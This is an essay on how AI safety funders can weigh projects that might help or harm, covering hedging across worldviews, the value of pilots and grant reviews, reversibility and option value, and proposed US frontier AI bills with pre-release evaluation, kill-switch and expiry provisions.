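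This kind of protection requires projects that depend on the same disputed question in opposite ways. If the two projects were each worth −1 to 2 units for unrelated reasons, the pair would be worth −2 to 4, and the funder still couldn't rule out harm. Independent projects make a loss less likely when the funder knows the odds, but they don't help when the funder has only a range of values and needs the worst case to be positive.

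Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* recommends dividing large amounts of money among projects based on different views, but accepts that smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area. A small donor who wants the field as a whole to do well whichever view is right should look at what others are funding. If nearly all the money supports one view, giving everything to a good project based on another does more to correct the imbalance than splitting the donation.

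### Projects that undo each other

Funding opposing campaigns can waste money. If one campaign persuades a government to give a few companies control of AI and another persuades it to reverse the decision, the policy ends up where it started. The calculation for Thornley's example assumes that each project keeps its effect when the other goes ahead, which may be false when both aim to change the same policy. The two campaigns might also make the issue more polarised, in which case funding both would be harmful on both views.

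Opposed views don't have to lead to opposed actions, though. One project might prepare for powerful AI arriving within three years, and another for it arriving in twenty. Each would achieve little if the other forecast proved right, but neither would undo the other's work. A funder who wants to hedge should prefer pairs like this to campaigns that work against each other.

The funder should also look for projects that are good on both views. In Thornley's example, splitting the money evenly gains only 1 unit on each view, so spending it all on a project worth 2 units on each view would be better. Interpretability research might qualify, since Ngo thought some of it robustly good. Supporters of each view could also agree to give up whichever project the other side considers most harmful.

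Some funders imagine the views as negotiators who bargain over the budget. Nuño Sempere objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) that the result depends on arbitrary factors such as how stubborn each side is or how well it negotiates. He suspects that funders would often do better to decide how much they value each outcome and maximize the total. That is good advice for funders who can assign those values and the relevant probabilities, but they could use expected value from the start. Bargaining appeals most to funders who can't settle on a single set of numbers.

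According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, its fund's model assigns a probability to each worldview and then combines several ways of settling disagreements between them, with an emphasis on bargaining. The model doesn't fully capture how donors, grantmakers and grant recipients affect one another's impact. A funder using such a model would have to check separately whether two grants that each look good are working against each other.

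## Valuing work that reveals whether a project helps or harms

A funder who can't tell whether a project will help or harm can sometimes pay to find out before deciding. The value of finding out depends on q and r, and on how likely the answer is to change the decision. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the project is certain to have an effect, so p = 1.

### What it is worth to know the sign

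Without more information, the funder can either back the project, which is worth (1 − q)B − qrB, or do nothing, which is worth zero. A funder who could learn the sign first would back the project only if it was going to help, which is worth (1 − q)B on average. Subtracting the better of the first two options from this gives

value of learning the sign = the smaller of qrB and (1 − q)B.

The first term is the expected harm a funder avoids if they would otherwise have gone ahead, and the second is the expected benefit a funder gains if they would otherwise have refused.

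Learning the sign becomes more valuable as the probability of harm, q, rises, but only up to the break-even probability, 1/(1 + r). With B at 100 and r at 1, it is worth 10 units if q is 10%, 40 if q is 40% and 50 if q is 50%, but only 40 if q is 60% and 10 if q is 90%. If harms are three times as large as benefits, the peak comes at a q of 25%, where the information is worth 75 units. Past the break-even point, the funder would refuse the project anyway, so learning the sign helps only if the project turns out to be good, which becomes less likely as q rises.

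If p is less than 1, the value shrinks in proportion. In the running example, with p at 0.2 and q at 40%, learning the sign is worth 8 units. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on statistical methods for health policy, calls this quantity the expected value of perfect information and notes that the expected value of new evidence cannot exceed it. A funder who pays more than the equivalent of 8 units for a study of this project's sign is overpaying, however good the study is.

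### Tests that make mistakes

Suppose q is 40% and r is 1, so backing the project without a test is worth 20 units. A pilot gives the correct result 70% of the time, whether the project helps or harms. If the funder goes ahead only after a good result, there is a 42% chance of gaining 100 units and a 12% chance of losing 100. That is worth 30 units, so the pilot adds 10.

A pilot that is right 60% of the time adds no value. The chances become 36% and 16%, so the expected value is still 20 units. A good result still lowers q to 31%, and a bad one raises it to 50%. But at 50% the project's expected value is zero, so the funder gains nothing by stopping.

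More generally, let a be the probability that a test approves a helpful project and b the probability that it approves a harmful one. For a funder who would otherwise go ahead, the test is useful only if

qr(1 − b) > (1 − q)(1 − a).

The left side is the harm that the test prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when it rejects good projects. For a funder who would otherwise refuse, the condition is (1 − q)a > qrb. When r is 1 and the test is equally accurate on good and bad projects, the two conditions together require the accuracy to be higher than both q and 1 − q. The table shows how many units of value a test adds in that case.

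| Probability of harm (q) | Best option without a test | Added by a 70% test | Added by a 90% test | Added by a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 40 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 60% | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Even a 90% accurate test is useless to someone who puts q at 10%, because a bad result would raise q only to 50%.

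Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Testing makes sense only between them, because below the lower threshold the doctor should not treat even if the test is positive, and above the upper one the doctor should treat even if it is negative. In one study, the thresholds for stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis were 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, who lose more if the doctor misses the disease, they were 0.08% and 23%.

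A funder's thresholds move in a similar way. The 70% pilot is useful when q is between 30% and 70% if r is 1, but between 12.5% and 44% if r is 3. These numbers are worth calculating instead of guessing. Most doctors in the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed said they would not treat a patient whose chance of tuberculosis was below 20% to 50%, although calculations put the break-even point at 2% to 3%. This may be because the doctors gave more weight to deaths caused by treatment than to deaths from the disease.

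Tests also cost money and can do damage. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) subtract these costs and harms from the value of the information. If the 70% pilot costs the equivalent of 5 units, the useful range of q shrinks from 30–70% to 35–65%.

They also compare ways of combining tests and find that a stricter rule can lower a project's value. Suppose the funder runs two independent 70% pilots on the project with a q of 40%. If the funder goes ahead only when both succeed, the project is worth about 26 units, less than with one pilot. If the funder goes ahead unless both fail, it is worth 34. When q is 60%, the stricter rule is better, at 14 units against 6.

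### Pilots and side-effect checks

A pilot gives evidence about whether a project helps or harms only if somebody measures the harm it might do. The organisers of a training course for AI safety researchers will probably count the graduates, but to find out whether the course did harm, they would also have to check how many went on to make AI more capable. This need not take long. One online commenter spent no more than 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. At least 14 were doing relevant work, and the commenter couldn't tell what the other four were doing. That is reassuring if the worry is that grantees leave the field, but relevant work can still do harm.

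The funder should also decide in advance which result would end the funding. *Review of Past Grants*, an online discussion, covers a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety that had not appeared after almost two years. A fund manager said there that the fund would now probably tie such payments to concrete criteria. Agreeing on the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application. The discussion was about whether recipients deliver what they promised, but a funder could use the same arrangement to stop paying if a particular harm appeared.

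For technical research, the most developed test is whether a project increases models' general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. For MT-Bench, which rates conversations by how well they match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the capability tests themselves. A project that raises a model's MT-Bench score may therefore have made it more capable without making it safer.

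This result is about benchmarks, but a funder needs to know about projects. A high correlation across models doesn't show that a particular method speeds up AI, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Judging a method requires the separate tests of safety and general ability that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. An even easier check, taken from their checklist for researchers, is to have researchers name one way their work hastens general capabilities or existential risks.

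A side-effect check can be useful even though it covers only one route to harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all harmful projects do their damage by speeding up AI, and that the check catches 80% of those, misses every other kind of harm and wrongly rejects 10% of good projects. It would then approve 60% of harmful projects. With q at 40% and r at 1, it would still raise the project's value from 20 units to 30, as much as the 70% pilot does, because it rarely rejects a good project. If it wrongly rejected more than about 27% of good projects, it would be useless.

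### Looking back at past grants

A review of old grants can improve the estimate of q for a whole class of projects, though it can't show whether a particular new grant will help or harm. Suppose a funder thinks that q for some kind of project is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, with r at 1. Backing such a project is worth 20 units on average. If a review showed which figure was right, the funder would continue at 20% and stop at 60%, raising the average to 30 units. The review adds as much per project as the 70% pilot, and the funder pays for it only once. If the two possible figures were 30% and 50%, the review would add nothing, since neither would be a reason to stop.

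When the Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well, an outside review already existed. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked up 23 grants worth about $800,000 and sorted them by outcome:

| Outcome | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 |
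| Not successful | 3 |
| Very little information | 6 |

None of these categories is for harm. A project that reached many people and misled them could count as more successful than expected. Sempere put Robert Miles's videos about AI in the top category because their average audience had grown from about 20,000 views to 107,000. But he added that the most important question was probably whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which he could not measure.

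By mid-2024, the fund had commissioned further evaluation, been unhappy with the results and begun looking for a better approach, according to one of its managers. The fund's closing announcement in 2026, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explains how the managers will spend the remaining money but does not mention a review of harmful grants. EA Funds has promised that the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will publish quarterly reports with impact assessments. However, EA Funds describes the likely results of grants as nothing, modest returns or an occasional big success. Unless the reports include a category for harm, they won't help anyone estimate q.

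Other funders also tend to look for successes. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its grants programme, because one large success can make up for many failures. Its main example is $143,000 given in 2023 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its share would now be worth $7.6 million, more than it has ever spent on the programme. The calculation treats later funding as a measure of value, but if the research turned out to be harmful, the extra money would increase the harm.

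The closest thing to a count of harmful grants comes from a funder of community-building who reviewed grants made and refused. The funder gave no figures, but said that a small number of grants had done real harm and that there were about as many serious missed opportunities.

The closed fund's records could support a better estimate. The fund made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million. If one in ten had an effect, and the results were independent, a review could estimate q to within about 11 percentage points. One participant in the video game discussion suggested spending 2% of grant money on outside evaluation, or about $700,000 over the fund's whole history.

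Reviewers would often disagree, though. Two people who had worked on the fund's grants argued about a game in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. The game attracted 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One knew of nobody it had persuaded to work on AI safety, while the other knew several people who had discovered ideas about safety through it. They could not agree on whether the game had any lasting effect, which reviewers must settle before they can decide whether the effect was good. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* describes a similar effort to compare past grants with their projected impact. In global health, however, researchers can at least count the people a programme reached.

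### Forecasts that depend on funding

A funder can also ask forecasters what would happen with and without a grant. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, the AI forecasting company FutureSearch did this for 18 AI safety proposals. It forecast the outcome of each proposal at three levels of funding, and the 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, explains why the wording of the question matters. Donors usually fund projects they expect to succeed, so a donation is itself evidence that a project will succeed. The forecaster therefore has to estimate what the donation would cause, not just how projects that get funded tend to do.

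For each proposal, FutureSearch asked whether someone outside the project would take a costly public action based on its work by the end of 2028. The last column below adds invented examples of questions about harm.

| Proposal | Outcome forecast | Chance with no donation and with full funding | A question that would bear on sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US on its campaign statements | 39%, 70% | Will a party that was neutral on AI regulation come out against it because of the campaign? |
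| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its new research | 37%, 59% | Will a company use the research to improve a product's general ability? |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes report using its tools in official evaluations | 21%, 31% | Will a company that adopts the tools drop another safeguard? |
| AI Safety Camp | Outside safety groups adopt two of its projects | 16%, 26% | How many participants will be making AI more capable in 2028? |

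All 18 outcomes are forms of uptake, such as citations, signatures or adoption. They provide evidence about p, the chance that a project has an effect, but hardly any about q. FutureSearch acknowledges that uptake is only a proxy for impact. It also warns that red flags get too little attention if they barely change the chance of uptake.

The omission could change which project a donor should choose. Suppose full funding raises one project's chance of having an effect by 31 points and another's by 10, and a success is worth 100 units for both. If r is 1 and q is 40% for the first project and 10% for the second, funding the first is worth 6.2 units and funding the second is worth 8. If q for the first were 60%, funding it would instead result in an expected loss of 6.2 units.

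Uptake is also an imperfect measure of p. FutureSearch says that many organisations already use Transluce's tools privately, and that its low forecast mostly reflects their reluctance to name outside suppliers in official documents. The forecasts are uncertain too. For a project to verify how AI models are trained, FutureSearch estimated an 11% chance of success without a donation, while an ordinary AI agent that it gave the same question estimated 28%. That 17-point difference is slightly larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expected full funding to add.

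Donors can choose their own outcomes, so they could ask for forecasts about harm, but good questions are hard to find. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to suggest near-term events that would shift people's beliefs about a later outcome, such as a recession. For 293 questions, they then checked how far prediction market prices moved when each event was settled. The best models, current in early 2026, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a plausible indicator often carries little information.

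The benchmark also counts any shift in belief, but a forecast about harm is useful to a funder only if some answer would change the decision. The 60% pilot would score above zero on such a measure but be worth nothing to the funder, because none of its possible results would change the decision.

### Near-term evidence and long-run effects

Someone who cares about the next million years might object that none of this evidence covers the period that matters, because a project could pass every test by 2030 and still make the distant future worse.

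The size of this problem depends on f, the probability that later events reverse the sign of a project's effect. If r is 1, a near-term test is worth 1 − 2f times as much for the long run as for the near term, with B measured in the same units. With f at 0.45, the 70% pilot adds 1 unit instead of 10, which might still be a lot if B is very large. If f is exactly 0.5, the pilot has no long-run value. Someone who doesn't know whether f is above or below 0.5 can't tell whether to follow the pilot's result or do the opposite. Near-term evidence can't confirm a long-run benefit, but it can improve the odds for anyone who thinks early effects are more likely to last than to reverse.

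Much of the disagreement about safety work is over harms that would appear within years. If a technique makes AI products better, companies will probably start using it. If a campaign turns a political party against regulation, or a course mostly trains people for jobs building more capable systems, that should also be visible fairly soon. A funder whose doubts are mainly about such harms can resolve some of them by waiting for results, although waiting has drawbacks. A funder can't test in this way whether humans would govern the distant future better than AI systems would.

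Seeing a project's effects does not always show whether it helped or harmed on balance. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker considered RLHF, the method of training models on human ratings, the strongest candidate among technical safety projects for having done harm by speeding up AI. Its commercial use has been obvious for years, but people still disagree about whether it was good on balance, because they disagree about how soon companies would have found something similar and how much researchers learned from it about aligning stronger models. More data on its use would not resolve either disagreement.

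### When the information does harm

Some tests are dangerous to run, and others produce results that are dangerous to publish. A small trial of a training method may show a company how to build a stronger model. In the example with q at 40%, the 70% pilot adds 10 units, so it is worth running only if its cost and expected harm total less than 10 units. A smaller pilot reduces some harms, such as the annoyance a campaign causes, but an idea can spread just as far from a small experiment as from a large one.

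A bad result can be the most dangerous kind to publish. If a check finds that a method would greatly speed up AI, the safety funder will drop it, but a company that reads the report may take it up. Suppose a perfect test would add 40 units of value and has a 40% chance of a bad result. If publishing a bad result gives a company a 50% chance of doing the same damage that the funder avoided, publication reduces the test's value by 20 units on average, or half.

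Forecasts raise the same problem, because a forecast that some line of research will soon succeed could attract the people a safety funder hoped to discourage. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda based partly on experts' ratings of possible questions, lists how to guard and share forecasting data as an open question. Judging by their ratings, the experts placed a very high value on reporting AI forecasts carefully.

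Reviews of past grants can hurt the grantees. Sempere kept his individual assessments private because most grantees had probably taken sensible risks, and public criticism could distress them or lead others to treat them badly. The assessments were also fairly speculative, and a mistake could do a grantee disproportionate harm. He showed the assessments to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful.

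Complete secrecy is also a problem, because when a funder quietly rejects a harmful project, the next funder has to judge it from scratch. Reviewers could publish what share of grants did harm, and how, without naming the projects, and give other funders the details in confidence. That would let outsiders estimate q without drawing attention to the methods most likely to be misused.

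## Choosing between reversible steps and large irreversible bets

Besides testing a project before starting it, people can limit harm by choosing a project whose effects they can undo if it goes wrong. A company can drop a safety policy that turns out badly, but nobody can recall a dangerous research result once others have read it.

### What reversibility is worth

Let v be the share of the harm that somebody can undo after detecting it, allowing for the cost of undoing it. A backfire then does r(1 − v) × B of lasting harm instead of r × B. For a project that is certain to have an effect, the expected value becomes

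B[(1 − q) − qr(1 − v)].

Being able to undo harm has the same effect as lowering the harm ratio. If a project's harms are three times as large as its benefits but people can undo two thirds of the harm, the project is worth the same as one whose harms are permanent and equal to its benefits.

The table compares a project whose harm is permanent with one where people can undo 80% of the harm. B is 100 and r is 1. The last column shows how many times larger the irreversible project would have to be to match the reversible one.

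| Probability of harm (q) | Irreversible (v = 0) | Mostly reversible (v = 0.8) | Size needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 40 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 20 | 52 | 2.6 |
| 45% | 10 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 49% | 2 | 41 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | No size is enough |

When q is 10%, there is little harm to undo, so a funder can mostly ignore reversibility. As q approaches 50%, the irreversible project loses nearly all its value, while the reversible one keeps almost half its naive value of 100. A high probability of harm is therefore a reason to prefer reversible work, but with v at 0.8, even the reversible project does net harm once q exceeds the break-even probability of 83%.

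Some irreversible bets are much more than 2.6 times as large as the alternative, especially if they might prevent extinction. At a q of 40%, a bet ten times as large is worth 200 units, against 52 for the reversible project. But the large bet's value is far more sensitive to q. If q could be between 20% and 50%, the value of the large bet ranges from 600 units down to zero, and that of the reversible project from 76 down to 40. If q is 52%, the large bet has an expected loss of 40 units, while the reversible project is still worth about 38.

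People can only undo harm that they notice. If they could undo 80% of the harm but would notice only half the backfires, v is 0.4, and the project with a q of 40% is worth 36 units instead of 52. Brinkman warns that failures in AI safety often stay hidden, and when one does, v is zero however easy the repair would have been.

Reversible work can also lose its benefits if someone later undoes it. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, points out that lasting changes tend to be hard to reverse, so people often have to trade off persistence against reversibility. We may want future people to be able to undo our work if they understand the world better than we do, but we may not if their values are worse than ours.

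To allow for this, let w be the share of the benefit that somebody later undoes by mistake or on purpose. Making a project reversible is worthwhile only if

qrv > (1 − q)w.

If a project has a 40% chance of doing harm, the harm would be as large as the benefit, and later decision-makers would undo a bad result 80% of the time, then making the project reversible raises its expected value only if they would undo a good result less than 53% of the time. If they would undo good and bad results equally often, making this project reversible lowers its expected value.

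### The cost of waiting

Some projects can't be made reversible. A funder can still wait for better evidence before starting one, but the project may be worth less by then. Let d be the fraction by which waiting shrinks the project's value, whether that value is positive or negative.

With q at 40% and r at 1, a 70% accurate pilot that took no time would raise the project's value from 20 units to 30, as before. After a delay the figure is 30(1 − d), which is more than 20 only if d is below one third. For a 90% accurate test, the limit is 60%. When r is 1 and a test has the same accuracy, a, on good and bad projects, waiting is worthwhile if

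(a − q)(1 − d) > 1 − 2q.

When q is 50% or more, the right side is zero or negative. Without a test, the funder would refuse the project, so waiting for any test with accuracy above q loses only the price of the test.

Suppose that AI is advancing fast enough to halve the value of a safety project every year. The project loses a third of its value in seven months, so the 70% pilot is worth waiting for only if it finishes by then. The 90% test must finish within about 16 months. If the value halves every six months instead, both limits halve too. The limits are also tighter if a delay reduces the benefit but not the possible harm. In that case, the 70% pilot is worth waiting for only if the benefit shrinks by less than 24%.

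Reversible projects need less testing. With v at 0.8, starting immediately is worth 52 units. Running the 70% pilot first would reduce that to about 40, even if the pilot took no time, because it would reject good projects to avoid harm that people could mostly undo anyway. Even a perfect test would be worth waiting for only if d were below 13%.

### Quasi-option value

Economists developed this reasoning for decisions about the environment. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed whether to develop a natural area when nobody knew how much people would value it in future. Preserving the area lets people decide again once they know more, which they can't do after developing it. A calculation that treats both choices as final leaves out this advantage, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Claude Henry showed in the same year that people who replace uncertain benefits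 with their averages before choosing will make irreversible decisions too often. Both results hold even for people who aren't averse to risk.

In the running example, the project would be worth 20(1 − d) if the funder waited without learning anything, and 30(1 − d) if it waited for the 70% pilot. The difference, 10(1 − d), is the quasi-option value, while the delay itself loses 20d. If d is 20%, the funder gains 8 units from learning and loses 4 from the delay, so waiting is better.

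Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, the expected profit in present value is $600 if the company builds now and $773 if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. The company should therefore wait, although building now would be profitable on average.

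The same is true of a safety project. A positive expected value shows that funding it now is better than never funding it, but funding it next year might be better still. EA Forum's *Option value* lists three conditions that make delay valuable: the costs and benefits are uncertain, people can learn more about them over time, and the decision can be postponed. If any of these is missing, there is no reason to wait.

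Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel's *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) applies this to social movements, using effective altruism as its example. Effective altruism could become openly political, or grow large, more easily than it could return to being apolitical or small. Schubert and Garfinkel define a decision's reversibility as one divided by the direct cost of going back. Here, if a backfire does 100 units of harm and going back removes all of it at a cost of 20 units, v is 0.8.

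Schubert and Garfinkel don't treat reversibility as decisive, because a strategy that is much better on average may be worth adopting even if nobody can ever abandon it. Reversibility has no value to someone already certain about a strategy, or to someone deeply uncertain with no way to learn more. It matters most to people who are uncertain now but expect to know more later.

They add that people usually know least about the decisions that are hardest to reverse. A movement that has never been political has no experience of politics, and it can't try politics for a year if the change is permanent. A funder should therefore expect the range for q to be wider for an irreversible project than for a familiar reversible one.

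They also argue that a group with repeated opportunities to make an irreversible decision will almost certainly make it eventually, as long as the probability never falls below some minimum above zero. Declining once therefore keeps the option open only until the next opportunity. At 2% a year, the probability that the group has made the decision within 50 years is 64%.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggests that people who don't know how to improve the distant future take actions that are fairly clearly good, build up options and learn more. Options are useful here only if people learn something that changes their choice before an irreversible event removes those options.

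### When doing nothing is also irreversible

*Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* describes a common argument that people should hold off on an irreversible action if they could still take it later, even if it would be right to act were this their only chance. In AI, it is often doubtful that they could still take the action later. A funder who waits two years to support work on a particular danger may find that companies have already released the systems the work was meant to make safe.

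Other people's choices can also close an option. Suppose ten companies know of a dangerous training method, and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing it in any year. The chance that at least one publishes it within five years is 92%. A company that keeps quiet lowers this chance slightly, but it can't preserve the option of secrecy on its own.

Karnofsky made a similar argument about AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from these companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others who want to win the race would take over most of the money and talent. He has a large financial interest in this being true, since his wife co-founded Anthropic. If he is right, a cautious company that stops work doesn't preserve the current situation, and may not be able to regain its influence later.

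The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries (second edition, February 2026), calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, while waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. In the symbols used here, early action has a high q and waiting has a high d.

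The dilemma is worst for measures that are hard to undo. If a government can drop a bad measure easily, it can act on weak evidence and correct itself later. Companies can sometimes try measures out first, because a company can abandon a failed policy much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Karnofsky thinks a leading AI company can reduce risk partly by prototyping policies that regulators could later make compulsory.

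Fast progress raises d for most safety measures. Senator Adam Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress can't wait because the technology is advancing much faster than people originally assumed. But d depends on the kind of work. Karnofsky suggested that a few months with AI systems of roughly human ability might provide millions of person-years of research. If so, some safety research will be much cheaper later, and a funder who saves money for that period may lose little or even gain. But rules and security measures needed before that period would lose nearly all their value if they came after it.

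Delaying AI itself has different effects from delaying a safety measure. A law that slows the development of more powerful systems gives everyone more time to test other measures, which lowers d for all of them, but it also postpones any benefits of advanced AI.

A small first step can be irreversible if it uses up the only opportunity for a larger one. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than a rival proposal and could prevent stronger regulation later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak law is worth 10 units and a strong one 100. If passing the weak law cuts the chance of getting the strong one from 30% to 15%, it gains 10 units but loses 15 in expectation. If the weak law instead builds support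 for the strong one, it is worth more than 10 units. So a funder considering a modest law should also ask how it would change the chance of a better one.

### Options that other people control

Wiblin suggested preparing policies for both centralising and spreading control of AI, so that governments could choose between them later. Karnofsky objected, telling 80,000 Hours that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A company or charity that keeps an option open will decide for itself whether to use it, but someone who gives an option to a government doesn't know who will be in power later or whether they will share the goals of its designers.

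The objection fits the earlier formula for reversibility if v is the share of the harm that a future government prevents by reversing bad policies, and w is the share of the benefit that it destroys by reversing good ones. For example, a policy with a q of 40% and an r of 1 would be worth 20 units if it were permanent.

| How often the government makes the right choice | v | w | Value of the policy |
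|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The future government acts as a test, so one that is 70% reliable adds as much as a 70% accurate pilot. A government that is right only half the time halves the policy's value. If the next administration is equally likely to be 80% or 40% reliable, its average reliability is 60%, and the option adds nothing.

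A new power may also do harm in other ways. Officials with the authority to shut down dangerous AI systems could use it to punish a company they dislike, and a funder should include that possibility in the policy's own q and r. Karnofsky's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that a new government power is harmless until somebody uses it, but it doesn't rule out designing one that is limited by courts, narrow conditions and an end date.

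DiGiovanni has a broader doubt, which also applies to building capacity instead of policies, for example by training researchers, saving money or improving forecasts. This work is supposed to leave future people better placed to act, whatever they learn, but DiGiovanni argues that any concrete way of doing it will also have large unintended effects, including on "lock-in events" that permanently settle some feature of the future. Nobody understands these effects well, so building capacity has the same problem as trying to influence those events directly.

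A training course for safety researchers is one example. It can have irreversible effects even though the funder can stop paying for it at any time. The graduates keep what they learned, and if many of them go to work on making AI more capable, cancelling the course won't bring them back. The funder's ability to stop paying limits future harm, but it can't be used to estimate v for the harm already done.

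One defender of capacity-building argued that ignorance should count in its favour, because much of its value comes from letting people act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replied that this doesn't help if unintended effects still dominate the total. That worry, like the rest of the argument about unawareness, is weaker over the next few decades than over the very long run. Saying that capacity-building has "option value" doesn't by itself justify giving it a lower q than other work.

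### Three designs for regulating frontier AI

In late 2026, members of the US Congress were considering several ways to regulate frontier AI (the most powerful models). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Here the uncertain bet is releasing a new model, but the same symbols apply.

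The MONITOR Act, introduced by Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. How useful this is depends on whether anyone could undo the harm from a release. Suppose a good release produces 100 units of value, a harmful one loses 1,000, and the chance of harm, q, is 10%. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, nobody can recall them and v is zero. Releasing without a test then loses 10 units on average, while releasing only if the model passes a 90% accurate test gains 71. Waiting for the test is right unless the delay destroys nearly all the value.

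Now suppose the company keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, so that it could undo 90% of the harm by withdrawing the model. Releasing the model immediately and testing it first are then each worth 80 units, so any delay makes approval worse than immediate release. The 90% figure assumes that harm builds up slowly. If somebody uses the model to cause a deadly pandemic, withdrawing it can't undo the deaths, and v is again close to zero. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that approval is most valuable for models that companies can't withdraw and for dangers that arrive all at once.

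Approval also depends on having good tests. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting an earlier bill, argues that adequate tests don't exist yet. Experts can learn a lot by attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but they can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. The article adds that scientists will have to rebuild the tests as models gain new abilities, so a test that is accurate now may become inaccurate later.

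A legal deadline can limit the delay by letting a company release its model if the government hasn't finished evaluating it by then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this kind of pre-release check is only as effective as the evaluating agency's capacity allows. In the running example, with a q of 40% and a 90% accurate test, testing every release raises the average value from 20 to 50 units. If the agency finishes only half its tests before the deadline, the average is 35. Hiring more evaluators would then do as much good as improving the test, without lengthening the wait.

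The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, either internally or to the public. Evaluators already there could detect problems sooner, which raises v. If harm accumulates evenly over a year, stopping it after one month prevents 92% of it, and stopping it after six months prevents half. Testing before internal deployment also covers harm a model might do before its release. But evaluators who work closely with a company for years may start to share its assumptions, and would then make the same errors as its staff.

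Detecting harm doesn't help if the company can't stop it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a separate bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This would raise v directly and, unlike approval, wouldn't delay every release. The shutdown mechanism would be worth more alongside embedded evaluators, who could find the harm it is needed to stop.

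The SAFE AI Act could also slow AI development. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or limit the resources used to develop them. That could reduce the value lost by waiting for other measures. If the value of a safety project halved every two years instead of every year, the 70% pilot could take 14 months instead of seven.

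But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If the value of regulation halves every year, 65% of it will be lost by then, and if it halves every two years, 41%. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately. Starting with the emergency power makes sense if it is easy to withdraw and the permanent rules are not. In a press release from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Don Beyer, a sponsor, said that Congress had to act swiftly and also get it right. The 18-month wait makes it harder to act swiftly, and it helps to get the rules right only if regulators learn something in that time that would change them.

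Expiry clauses limit how long a mistaken order can last. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the July version of that bill, which would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

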